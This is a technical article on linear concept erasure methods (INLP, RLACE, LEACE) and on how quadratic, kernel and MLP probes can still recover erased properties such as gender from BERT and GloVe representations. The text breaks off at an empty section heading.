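# Recovering concepts with quadratic and nonlinear probes after linear concept erasure

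## Probes and linear concept erasure

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods that edit the vectors inside a neural network so that a linear classifier can no longer use them to predict a chosen property, such as a person's gender. The founding methods date from 2020 to 2023. Researchers wanted them for fairness, since a hiring model is less able to discriminate by gender if its internal vectors carry no usable trace of it. They also wanted them for interpretability, since a network that behaves differently once a property is erased was presumably relying on that property. The inventors acknowledged from the start that the methods only protect against linear classifiers. Classifiers that can draw curved boundaries often still recover the property from the edited vectors, so it is unclear in what sense the property has been removed.

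### Gender in short biographies

Much of the early work uses the *Bias in Bios* dataset (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). To build it, they searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name, the words "is a" and a job title. They collected 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. A classifier has to predict each person's occupation from everything after the first sentence. In their example, a fictitious registered nurse named Nancy Lee, that text describes where she graduated and her experience with weight loss surgery and patient support. Because such biographies usually refer to their subject as "he" or "she", De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred a binary gender for each person from the pronouns, a simplification they acknowledge leaves some people out.

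Deleting first names and pronouns did not solve the fairness problem. The classifiers still recognised surgeons of one gender, for example, more reliably than surgeons of the other, and the gaps still followed each occupation's existing gender imbalance. The rest of the wording evidently reveals gender as well, which is one reason to edit the vectors instead of the text.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns a biography into a vector, or list of numbers, at each of its layers. This vector is the biography's *representation* at that layer. Experimenters usually take the last layer's vector at a marker that precedes the text. In the base version of BERT, this vector has 768 numbers, so each biography is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Each point has a *concept label*, here female or male, which records the property that the researcher wants to erase. A *probe* is a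 classifier trained to predict the concept label from the representations while the network stays frozen. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the 768 numbers with a threshold, so its decision boundary is flat.

Probe accuracy should be compared with the *majority baseline*, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) uses a set of biographies in which the more common gender accounts for 53.52 percent, so the baseline is 53.52 percent. A linear probe on the BERT representations before erasure scored 99.32 percent. *Leakage*, the probe's accuracy minus the baseline, was therefore 45.8 percentage points.

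Two summaries of the points matter for erasure. The *class mean* is the average representation of biographies with the same concept label. The women's mean is μ₁, the men's mean is μ₀, and their difference is δ = μ₁ − μ₀. The *class covariance* is a matrix that records how widely each coordinate varies around the class mean and how each pair of coordinates varies together. For example, a round cloud of points and a cigar-shaped cloud with the same centre have equal means but different covariances.

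### INLP and RLACE: erasing what a classifier uses

An *eraser* is a function that edits representations to make the concept label harder to predict. Early erasers removed directions that a person had picked by hand, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions from data. INLP first trains a linear classifier to predict gender. The classifier's weights form a vector θ, and its output depends only on a representation's component along θ. INLP subtracts that component from every representation, projecting all points onto the hyperplane perpendicular to θ, so the classifier now gives every point the same score. INLP then trains a new classifier on the projected points, projects out its direction as well, and repeats until new classifiers do no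 better than the majority baseline or it reaches a preset number of rounds. For a binary label, each round removes one dimension. In a test with word vectors, a linear classifier still reached 80.7 percent accuracy after ten hand-picked directions were removed, compared with 54.4 percent after ten rounds of INLP.

One round of INLP is rarely enough. Ravfogel and colleagues reported in 2022 that, on frozen BERT representations, a single projection lowered accuracy at predicting gender only from 99.32 to 98.98 percent. A hundred projections lowered it to 53.21 percent, but they also lowered accuracy at predicting occupation from 79.14 to 71.94 percent.

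The direction that best separates two classes is in general not the direction in which their means differ, so projecting it out can leave the classes partly separable. Suppose the class means differ by one unit in each of two coordinates, so δ = (1, 1), and both classes have a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. The second coordinate separates the classes much better, and the best linear classifier weights it a hundred times as heavily, so θ = (1, 100). Projecting out θ removes almost all of the difference in the second coordinate but leaves 0.99 of the difference in the first. If the classes are normally distributed and equally common, a fresh classifier still gets about 69 percent right. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a corresponding result for least-squares regression. The best regressor lies along (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the representations and y the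 labels, but the only direction whose removal makes regression useless is Xᵀy, the covariance between representation and label.

The same 2022 paper introduced relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), which chooses the projection and the classifier against each other. The user fixes the number k of dimensions to sacrifice. The method then looks for the solution of a minimax game,

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ),

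in which the weights θ make the prediction loss as small as possible while the projection P, which removes k dimensions, makes it as large as possible. Projections of a fixed rank are awkward to search, because the average of two of them is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches the larger set of all their weighted averages. It takes a gradient step that improves the classifier, then a gradient step on P that worsens it, then moves P back into the permitted set, and goes round again. The matrix it ends with is close to a true projection. With k = 1, gender accuracy on frozen BERT fell to 52.48 percent, slightly under the baseline, and occupation accuracy hardly moved (78.86 percent). So one direction could do what had cost INLP about a hundred.

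### Linear guardedness means equal class means

The INLP paper calls representations "guarded" when no classifier of a given kind predicts the label more accurately than always guessing the majority class. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) replaces accuracy with expected loss. It defines representations as having *linear guardedness* when, for every loss function that is convex in the prediction, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. The paper proves that this condition holds exactly when all class means are equal.

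One direction of the proof uses only the convexity of the loss. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction. For a linear predictor, that average is the prediction at the class mean. If the class means coincide, this prediction is the same for every class, so a constant predictor that always outputs it does at least as well as the linear predictor.

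For the converse, take a binary label Z and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes, and suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant. That constant gives everyone the probability p, the share of class 1. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights, at θ = 0, is

E[(p − Z)X] = −Cov(X, Z) = −p(1 − p)δ.

If δ were not zero, a small step of the weights along δ would lower the loss, contrary to the assumption. By the last equality, the covariance between the representation and a binary label is the mean difference times a number. The research group EleutherAI derives this equality, which will matter again later, in a blog post on a variant of the method.

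This half of the theorem requires more of the loss than convexity. In Belrose and colleagues' general version, the loss must have bounded partial derivatives, and its derivative with respect to a wrong category's score must never be zero or depend on which other category is correct. Because guardedness covers all convex losses, one loss that meets these conditions, such as cross-entropy, is enough. The theorem also assumes that the representations have a finite mean and that every class has positive probability. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) later extended both halves to polynomial predictors.

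Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem guarantees less about it than people tend to assume. Suppose every man has the value 0 on some coordinate, while 90 percent of the women have −1 and the other 10 percent have +9. Both means are 0, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95 percent of people correctly if the genders are equally common. Logistic regression would not find this threshold, because its best weight on that coordinate is zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. Some linear scores can still be informative by that measure when the means are equal, but a linear probe fitted to the optimum of a strictly convex loss gives a constant score on its fitting data, and so an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The safe conclusion is that linear probes trained in the ordinary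 way do no better than a constant prediction.

Equality across the whole dataset also doesn't guarantee equality within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed in 2020 that gender could be guarded across all biographies but still recoverable among nurses alone, so in their fairness experiments they trained each round's classifier on the biographies of one randomly chosen occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues have since proved that, for binary labels, when the task label and the concept label are associated, linear guardedness cannot hold both overall and within each task group unless the linear signal for the task is also removed.

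### LEACE

Making the means equal doesn't require training a classifier. An affine eraser, which multiplies the representation by a matrix and adds a constant vector, makes the means equal exactly when the matrix sends the covariance c = Cov(X, Z) to zero. Many matrices do this. The simplest is the one used in Mean Projection (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*), which subtracts only the component along δ. In the paper's tests, this single projection guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

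LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine eraser that equalises the means at the smallest mean squared change to the representations. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean of all representations, W is the whitening matrix (the inverse square root of their overall covariance matrix), W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, and P is the orthogonal projection onto the direction Wc. The formula subtracts μ from x and multiplies by W, which rescales the representations so that they have the same variance in every direction. It then keeps only the component along Wc, multiplies it by W⁺ to undo the whitening, and subtracts the result from x.

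For a label with k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions. A binary label therefore loses one direction, or none if the class means are already equal. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier trained afterwards still beat the majority baseline.

The whitening determines what replaces the removed component. For example, a representation might have two coordinates, A and A + Z, where A and the label Z are independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1. The class means differ only in the second coordinate. Mean Projection sets that coordinate to zero, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE sets it to A, its best linear prediction from the first coordinate, for an average squared change of 1. Both results have equal class means. They also contain the same information,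 because both methods discard exactly the component along δ and a linear map turns one result into the other. LEACE therefore changes the representation less than Mean Projection, but it protects no better against a sufficiently flexible probe.

Fitting LEACE requires concept labels, but applying it does not. It applies the same function to every point, so it cannot add information about the label. EleutherAI warns that an "oracle" variant, which shifts each point according to its own label, can add such information, so a deep network trained on the result sometimes extracts the concept better than it could before erasure.

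Even a small edit can damage useful features. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained 30 small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, with two features on opposite ends of one axis. Erasing one feature with LEACE reduced its detection to chance but more than doubled the other's reconstruction error, from 0.0203 to 0.0440. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, address this kind of loss with SPLINCE, a projection that gives the same linear guarantee as LEACE and also preserves the exact covariance between the representation and a task label, such as occupation. However, SPLINCE and LEACE lead to the same predictions if a linear task classifier is refitted afterwards without regularisation.

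### How exactly the means match

LEACE makes the class means exactly equal on the data used to fit it. Mean Projection also does this, as does spectral attribute removal, a related method, when it removes the full range of the covariance. INLP and RLACE only approximate this equality. Both rely on classifier performance and stop after a finite number of steps, none of which sets δ to zero. On a BERT model fine-tuned for occupation prediction, a linear probe still scored 54.59 percent after rank-1 RLACE, about one point above the baseline.

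A linear probe can score at the baseline accuracy even when δ, the difference between the class means, is not zero. If 90 percent of the examples belong to one class and the two means are close together, predicting the majority class for every example gives the highest accuracy, although a linear predictor can still lower the loss. So when a nonlinear probe recovers gender after INLP or RLACE, a remaining difference in means could explain the result. An experimenter has to measure δ, or make the means exactly equal, before attributing the recovery to anything else.

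LEACE removes all linearly available information about a concept from the data it is fitted on but, as He and colleagues point out, not necessarily from new data. For normally distributed classes of equal size and equal covariance, with 768 coordinates and the 255,710 training biographies used in INLP's experiments, sampling error in the estimated means would leave a true mean difference of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. An ideal linear probe could use that difference to score about two percentage points above chance, though a probe trained on the eraser's own fitting data would have no mean difference to learn from. More recent work often builds on LEACE. For example, some variants of *MANCE* (2026), an eraser aimed at nonlinear probes, first fit LEACE on the training data and apply it to every split, then target the remaining signal.

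## How a probe can read a label when the class means are equal

When the class means are equal, a linear probe cannot lower its loss, but a probe that also multiplies coordinates together can still read the label. The simplest signal it can use is a difference between the class covariances.

### The quadratic probe

A *quadratic probe* gives a representation x the score

s(x) = xᵀQx + bᵀx + c

and predicts class 1 when the score is positive. Q is a symmetric matrix of weights, b is a vector of weights and c is a number. If Q is zero, what remains is a linear probe. The term xᵀQx adds up the products of all pairs of coordinates, including each coordinate's square, with a weight for every product. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use scores of this kind to detect harmful prompts from a language model's representations.

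For two normally distributed classes, no other kind of probe can do better. Suppose both classes have mean μ, class 1 has covariance Σ₁ and makes up a share p of the examples, and class 0 has covariance Σ₀. The rule that is right most often picks whichever class is more probable given x. By Bayes' theorem, that means comparing p·f₁(x) with (1 − p)·f₀(x), where the density of each class is

f(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)).

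The logarithm of the ratio is positive when class 1 is more probable, so it can serve as the score:

s(x) = ½(x − μ)ᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)(x − μ) + ½ log(|Σ₀|/|Σ₁|) + log(p/(1 − p)).

Only the first term depends on x, and it is quadratic, with Q = ½(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹). If the covariances are equal, Q vanishes, every point gets the same score and the best rule is to guess the majority class. If they differ, the probe can use the difference to predict the label. If D = Σ₁ − Σ₀ is the *covariance difference*, then Q = ½Σ₀⁻¹DΣ₁⁻¹, so Q has the same rank as D.

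Statisticians call this rule quadratic discriminant analysis, and the tutorial *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2019) confirms that it is optimal for Gaussian classes. Equal class means are a standard reason to use it. *StatPatternRecognition*, a paper on software for particle physicists, notes that the linear discriminant is useless when two classes have the same centre and differ only in spread, while the quadratic one can help substantially.

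### What an affine eraser leaves behind

When an affine eraser replaces x with Ax + b, the constant b shifts both classes equally and doesn't change their covariances. The matrix A turns each class covariance Σ into AΣAᵀ, so the covariance difference D becomes ADAᵀ.

For LEACE and Mean Projection, A has the form I − δvᵀ, where δ is the difference between the class means and v is a vector with vᵀδ = 1. Mean Projection uses v = δ/‖δ‖². LEACE uses v = Σ⁻¹δ/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the overall covariance, here assumed invertible. Both erasers change x only by adding a multiple of δ. For any direction u perpendicular to δ, the component of the edited representation along u is uᵀx − (uᵀδ)(vᵀx) = uᵀx, because uᵀδ = 0. Both erasers therefore preserve each class's variance along u and its covariance between any two such directions.

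So if the first coordinate axis points along δ, the eraser changes only the first row and column of D. For BERT's 768 coordinates, D has 295,296 distinct entries, and 294,528 of them are unchanged. Even a hundred rounds of INLP, which project out a hundred perpendicular directions, leave a block of 223,446 distinct entries unchanged, about 76 percent of the total.

The number of entries gives little information about their size. An eraser that removes δ would remove the whole covariance difference D if D had the form δwᵀ + wδᵀ for some vector w, because all of its nonzero entries would then lie in the row and column of δ. D could come close to this form in a network where women and men differ in spread mainly along the direction in which they differ on average. But equalising the means does not give D this form, and removing a single direction lowers the rank of D by at most two.

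### Differences in spread and correlation

For a given covariance difference, a probe's best accuracy depends on how many directions share the difference. Suppose a coordinate is normally distributed with mean 0 in both genders, with variance 1 for men and 4 for women, and the genders are equally common. The optimal score is (3/8)x² − log 2, and the probe predicts "woman" when it is positive, which happens when |x| exceeds 1.36. About 83 percent of men fall below this threshold and about 50 percent of women fall above it, so the probe gets 66 percent right. A linear probe can do no better than guess here.

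With ten independent coordinates like this, the probe compares the sum of the ten squares with 18.5 and classifies 95 percent of men and 92 percent of women correctly, for an accuracy of 93 percent. Much weaker differences also accumulate. If the women's variance is only 1.2 times the men's, one coordinate gives 52 percent accuracy, but a hundred independent ones give 74 percent. A gender difference could therefore look negligible in each coordinate of a representation and still be easy to recover from all of them together.

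The classes can also have the same variance in every coordinate and differ only in how the coordinates vary together. Suppose two normally distributed coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 in both genders, with a correlation of +0.8 among women and −0.8 among men. Neither coordinate alone can help predict gender, because each has the same distribution in both genders. But the product x₁x₂ tends to be positive for women and negative for men. The optimal score is 4.44·x₁x₂, so the prediction depends only on the sign of the product, and it is correct with probability ½ + arcsin(0.8)/π, or about 80 percent.

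This is also a difference in spread, but along the diagonals. Women have nine times the variance of men along x₁ + x₂, and men have nine times the variance of women along x₁ − x₂. A researcher who checked only the variances of individual coordinates would miss it.

### Gender effects that cancel across occupations

A covariance difference of this kind can arise when a network represents gender differently in different contexts. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of female surgeons, male surgeons, female nurses and male nurses. One coordinate, h, is +1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses. Another coordinate, g, is +1 for female surgeons and male nurses and −1 for male surgeons and female nurses. Each coordinate also has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

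Among surgeons, g separates the genders almost perfectly, and among nurses it does so in the opposite direction. These effects cancel over the whole dataset. Women and men both average 0 on g and on h, so LEACE changes nothing. But the correlation between g and h is +0.8 among women and −0.8 among men. The sign of g·h identifies the gender correctly in 95.6 percent of cases.

These correlations are the same as in the Gaussian example, where the best probe was right only 80 percent of the time. The covariance matrices therefore don't determine how much a probe can recover. Here the points form four tight clusters, so few of them lie near the boundaries where the product changes sign, whereas many do in the Gaussian example.

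He and colleagues give the general accounting for a binary task label such as occupation. The covariance between the representation X and gender Z is

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

Here q is the share of surgeons, c₁ is the covariance between the representation and gender among surgeons, m₁ is the surgeons' mean representation and ρ₁ is the share of women among them. c₀, m₀ and ρ₀ are the same quantities for nurses. Equalising the overall means makes the left side zero, but the terms on the right can cancel without each being zero. He et al. also prove that LEACE leaves a linear gender signal within at least one of the two occupations whenever c₀ and c₁ are nonzero and not parallel, because LEACE removes only one direction and the gender signals in the two occupations lie along two. This holds even when gender and occupation are unrelated.

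Whether a probe can use such a signal without being told the occupation depends on what else the representation contains. He et al. describe a case in which the released representation is just the exclusive-or of a task bit (here, occupation) and a sensitive bit (gender), each a fair coin flip. This corresponds to having g without noise and without h. No probe can then recover gender from the representation alone, but anyone who knows the occupation can work it out. BERT's representations, by contrast, also let a linear classifier predict the occupation, so the second factor of the product is available to the probe.

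### Which moments a polynomial probe can use

Although the quadratic probe's optimality depends on the classes being normally distributed, it can use covariance differences without that assumption. Quirke and Belrose prove this as part of a general result about polynomial probes. A probe of degree N computes a weighted sum of products of up to N coordinates. The average of such a product over a class is a *moment* of that class, and its order is the number of coordinates multiplied. Means are first-order moments. When the class means are equal, the second-order moments are equal exactly when the class covariances are.

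Their first theorem applies to any loss that is convex in the prediction. If all moments up to order N are the same in every class, no polynomial probe of degree N achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. The proof for linear probes carries over because a polynomial probe's average score in a class is a weighted sum of that class's moments, so equal moments give equal average scores.

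The second theorem is the converse. If no probe of degree N beats the best constant, then the classes have the same moments up to order N. This requires the same conditions on the loss as in the linear case, which cross-entropy meets. The proof uses the gradient argument from the linear case, with X replaced by a product m(X) of at most N coordinates. If the class averages of m(X) differed, adding m(X) to the best constant with a small weight of the right sign would lower the loss.

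When the class means are exactly equal and N = 2, a quadratic probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant predictor if and only if the class covariances still differ after erasure. This holds even if the classes are not normally distributed.

Equal covariances do not protect against probes of higher degree. Let a and b be independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, let the label z also be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the representation have the three coordinates a, b and z·a·b. In both classes each coordinate averages 0 and has variance 1, and no two coordinates are correlated. Yet the product of all three is

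a · b · (z·a·b) = z,

because a² = b² = 1. A cubic probe is therefore always right, although no linear or quadratic probe beats a constant in convex loss. The construction extends to any order. With n coordinates, of which n − 1 are coin flips and the last is their product times z, all moments below order n agree, and a probe of degree n recovers the label perfectly.

### Equal moments limit the loss, not the accuracy

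Like the linear theorem, these results limit expected loss, not accuracy. For example, if one class follows the exponential distribution with mean 1, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones, and the other follows its mirror image about 1, both classes have mean 1 and variance 1. But 63 percent of the exponential values lie below 1 and 63 percent of the mirrored values lie above it, so a threshold at 1 is right 63 percent of the time.

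Fitting a logistic regression would not produce that threshold. With a weight of size 1, signed to favour the majority class on each side, its expected cross-entropy would be 0.80, compared with 0.69 for a constant prediction of one half. Its loss is slightly lower than the constant's on each of the many examples near the centre, but much higher on the few in the tails, where it is confidently wrong. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, regardless of confidence. The best possible rule reaches 77 percent accuracy with boundaries at 0, 1 and 2, which are the roots of the cubic x(x − 1)(x − 2).

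The three-coordinate example with a hidden product shows the same gap more sharply. If t is the sum of the coordinates, the quadratic score t² − 2t equals 3 at all four points of the positive class. In the negative class it equals −1 at three points and 15 at the fourth. The two classes have the same means and covariances, so the score averages 3 in both, as the theorem requires. But a quadratic probe that thresholds this score at 1 classifies seven of the eight points correctly, an accuracy of 87.5 percent.

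The gap matters for fairness because decisions usually apply a threshold to a score. *LEACE* proves that equal class means give every linear predictor the same average score in each class, a property it calls statistical parity. But if a hiring system used the exponential coordinate with a threshold of 1, it would accept 63 percent of one group and 37 percent of the other, even though their average scores were identical.

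Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, therefore define a second kind of guardedness, which limits leakage by requiring that no probe in a given family exceed the majority baseline's accuracy by more than a small amount ε. They prove that if the two classes are equally common and the limit holds for linear probes, then any linear yes-or-no classifier, whatever its task, gives nearly the same share of each answer in both classes. The difference between the classes in the share of yes answers, plus the difference in the share of no answers, is at most 4ε. In the hiring example, ε is 0.132 and the sum is 0.53, which equals the bound.

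The definition is motivated by a hypothetical classifier that always assigns probability ½ + Δ to the correct label. For small Δ, its accuracy is perfect but its cross-entropy is almost as bad as chance. If the weights are unrestricted, this example is less troubling than it looks, because multiplying them by a large number would make the classifier confident and drive its loss to zero. The example does apply to a heavily regularised probe, whose weights must stay small. The exponential example applies even when the weights are unrestricted, because larger weights only make its losses worse.

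### Kernel and MLP probes

A *kernel probe* is also a linear probe, but it acts on features φ(x) that a similarity function k(x, y) = φ(x)ᵀφ(y) defines implicitly. The linear theory carries over to these features: the probe can improve on a constant when the classes differ in their average φ(x). With the kernel (1 + xᵀy)², the features are the constant, the coordinates and their pairwise products, so the result is a quadratic probe. The Gaussian kernel goes further. It factorises as

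exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) = exp(−‖x‖²/2σ²) · exp(−‖y‖²/2σ²) · Σₙ (xᵀy)ⁿ/(n!σ²ⁿ),

where the sum runs over every n from zero upwards and so includes products of every order.

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means that two distributions with the same average kernel features must be identical. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use this property to train an eraser in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They penalise HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence whose population value, with characteristic kernels, is zero only if the representation and the label are independent. For a binary label, HSIC is proportional to the squared distance between the two classes' average features. A probe with a characteristic kernel can therefore in principle exploit any difference between the class distributions, even when the classes have equal means and covariances.

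In practice, a Gaussian kernel probe needs enough data to detect the difference between the classes. The kernel's expansion divides the order-n term by n!σ²ⁿ, so high-order products get little weight, especially when the kernel is wide. With a wide kernel and strong regularisation, the probe may therefore detect little beyond differences in means and covariances.

An *MLP probe* passes the representation through a layer of hidden units, each of which typically computes max(0, wᵀx + b), and then takes a weighted sum of the results. With enough units it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so it too can use moments of any order. But a few units are enough for many of the signals that a quadratic probe uses. Two units can compute |x|, which separates classes with variances 1 and 4 exactly as well as x² does. Four can compute |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|, which always has the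 same sign as x₁x₂. Three are enough to read the label from the coordinates a, b and z·a·b, where no quadratic probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction. An MLP probe's success after linear erasure therefore doesn't show whether the classes differ in covariance, in higher moments or both.

Even two linear classifiers in a row can recover the label if the first one makes a discrete choice. Ravfogel and colleagues consider four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with labels that no linear probe can predict better than chance. A four-way classifier with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) identifies the quadrant of each point, and a second classifier learns which label belongs to which quadrant. Each of the four scores is linear and carries no usable signal by itself, but choosing the largest is a nonlinear step. They also prove that this method fails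 when the first classifier has only two possible answers, though the proof covers only classifiers that output just two probability values.

### The cost of 295,296 products

A full quadratic probe on 768 coordinates has 296,065 weights, counting 294,528 for products of two different coordinates, 768 for squares, 768 for linear terms and one for the constant. A full cubic probe would need about 76 million. INLP's experiments had 255,710 training biographies, so even the quadratic probe would have more weights than examples. Without regularisation, it could usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if they were shuffled, so only its accuracy on new data is informative.

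Quadratic discriminant analysis needs fewer examples because it estimates two covariance matrices directly instead of fitting a separate weight to every product. As *Robust discriminant analysis* (2024) notes, each class must contain at least one more example than there are coordinates, or its covariance matrix has no inverse. This is easy to satisfy across all biographies but not always within one occupation. Among the 1,406 rappers in *Bias in Bios*, the less common gender has at most 703 biographies, too few for 768 coordinates. After LEACE, the representations occupy only 767 dimensions, so the class covariances have no inverse in the original 768, however much data there is. The experimenter has to drop the removed direction first or use a pseudoinverse.

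A covariance estimate made from just enough examples to be invertible can still be poor. *A Convex Optimization Approach to High-Dimensional Sparse Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2019) proves that when the number of coordinates is comparable to the number of examples, no method can reliably match the optimal quadratic rule without further assumptions. This holds even if the means are known and both covariance matrices are diagonal. Failing to recover gender from a few hundred examples is therefore weak evidence that the covariances are equal.

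There are two usual remedies. One is to penalise large weights and choose the strength of the penalty on held-out data. The other is to restrict Q to a low rank. Oldfield and colleagues write the quadratic term as

λ₁(u₁ᵀx)² + … + λ_R(u_Rᵀx)²,

a weighted sum of squares along R learned directions. At rank 10 this takes 7,690 numbers. They train the linear part first, freeze it and then fit the quadratic part, so any improvement is attributable to the products. One of their baselines is a simpler "bilinear" probe with the score xᵀBᵀBx. It can only add squares, never subtract them, so it cannot represent x₁x₂, the optimal score for coordinates with opposite correlations. A poor result from such a probe does not rule out a covariance difference.

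In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) give a reason to restrict a quadratic probe's rank rather than the number of products it uses. A low-rank probe remains low-rank after any invertible linear change of coordinates, while a sparse set of products generally does not remain sparse. They also prove that polynomials up to a fixed degree are the only finite-dimensional linear families of continuous probes that stay the same under all these changes and shifts of the origin. On a task about agreement between tokens, they found that adding a rank-one quadratic term raised AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points over linear probes, across several sizes of the language model Pythia.

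An unregularised quadratic probe can do exactly as well on the output of LEACE as on that of Mean Projection, because each is a linear map of the other. A penalty on the weights depends on how the coordinates are scaled, so a regularised probe may score differently on the two.

A low-rank probe works well when the covariance difference is concentrated in a few directions. If the difference is spread over many directions, the probe misses most of it. For example, if the women's variance is 1.2 times the men's in each of a hundred independent coordinates, the full quadratic rule is right 74 percent of the time, but a rule that uses only ten of the coordinates is right 58 percent of the time.

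## What nonlinear probes recovered after linear erasure

Nonlinear probes have recovered erased labels from word vectors, biographies, tweets, face images and chest X-rays. Some recovered almost everything and others very little, partly because of differences in the probes rather than the vectors.

### First checks on word vectors

GloVe, released in 2014, gives each English word one vector of 300 numbers, whatever sentence it appears in. For the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words and measured each word's component along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" as male and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female, and added 7,500 neutral words when fitting the eraser. They held out 30 percent of the words for testing.

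Before erasure, a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin, told the two genders apart perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, about chance. An MLP probe with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 percent, about 35 points above chance. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel, also a nonlinear probe, scored at chance on the same vectors, according to a footnote in the same paper.

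Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test in 2022 with RLACE. Removing a single direction reduced linear accuracy to almost 50 percent, but a Gaussian SVM and an MLP with 128 hidden units both scored above 90 percent.

These words make an easy test. The labels come from a direction in the vectors themselves, so a linear probe is bound to succeed before erasure, and choosing the most extreme words leaves out the ambiguous ones. Probes probably score highly after erasure largely because words with similar original gender components remain near each other. For a list of professions, Ravfogel and colleagues correlated each word's original gender component with the share of its 100 nearest neighbours that originally fell on one gender's side. The correlation was 0.852 before INLP and 0.734 after it. A probe that can draw a curved boundary around such groups doesn't need a difference in means to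 separate them.

Neither paper reports a nonlinear probe for gender after erasure in its main experiments on BERT biographies, and *LEACE* used logistic regression, a linear probe, in its test on the biographies. So the near-chance figures for biographies in these three papers apply only to linear probes.

### An eraser that works in a kernel's feature space

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested whether some kernel captures gender so completely that erasing it in that kernel's feature space would defeat every nonlinear probe. They used the same GloVe words without the neutral ones, scaled each vector to length 1, and split them into 7,350 for training, 3,150 for validation and 4,500 for testing. Before erasure, SVMs scored above 99 percent with every kernel tested, compared with a majority baseline of 50.58 percent.

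The kernelized eraser runs RLACE on a kernel's features φ(x) instead of on the vectors. RLACE needs only inner products, which the kernel supplies, but an exact version would take time proportional to the fourth power of the number of words. The experiments therefore used the Nyström approximation, which compares each word with 1,024 reference words and turns the similarities into 1,024 features. RLACE then found a projection P that removes one direction from these features. A new linear probe on the projected features scored 50.59 percent, so the erasure worked within the feature space.

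A projected feature vector is not a word vector, though, and most applications need a word vector. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a network g that takes the original vector x and returns an edited vector of the same size. Its training loss is

‖Pφ(x) − φ(g(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)φ(g(x))‖².

The first term is small when the edited vector's features match the projected features of the original, and the second is small when the edited vector has no component along the erased direction. The network has two hidden layers, of 512 and 300 units, and adds its output to its input, so it only has to learn the change.

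They then trained new probes on the edited vectors. Some used the same kernel and settings as the eraser. Others used different kernels with fixed settings: a cubic polynomial, a Gaussian, a Laplace kernel (which resembles the Gaussian but sums absolute differences between coordinates), a sigmoid kernel and two mixtures of kernels. The last probe was an MLP with 128 hidden units. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over eraser settings and four runs.

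| Eraser's kernel | Probe with the same kernel and settings | Cubic polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | Linear | Uniform mixture | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 54 | 49 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 55 | 49 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 59 | 49 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 61 | 59 | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 49 | 98 | 93 | 89 | 65 | 64 | 97 |
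| Uniform mixture | 49 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 58 | 49 | 97 |

After linear erasure, a linear probe scored close to the baseline, while the cubic, Gaussian, Laplace and MLP probes recovered gender for 93 to 98 percent of the words. Replacing the linear eraser with a nonlinear one barely changed the accuracy of those four probes. Nonlinear erasers protected better, though unevenly, against probes that used the eraser's own kernel, but this protection didn't carry over even to a polynomial kernel with other settings. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that no single kernel they tried contains all the gender information, and called exhaustive nonlinear erasure an open problem.

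### How much the mapping network explains

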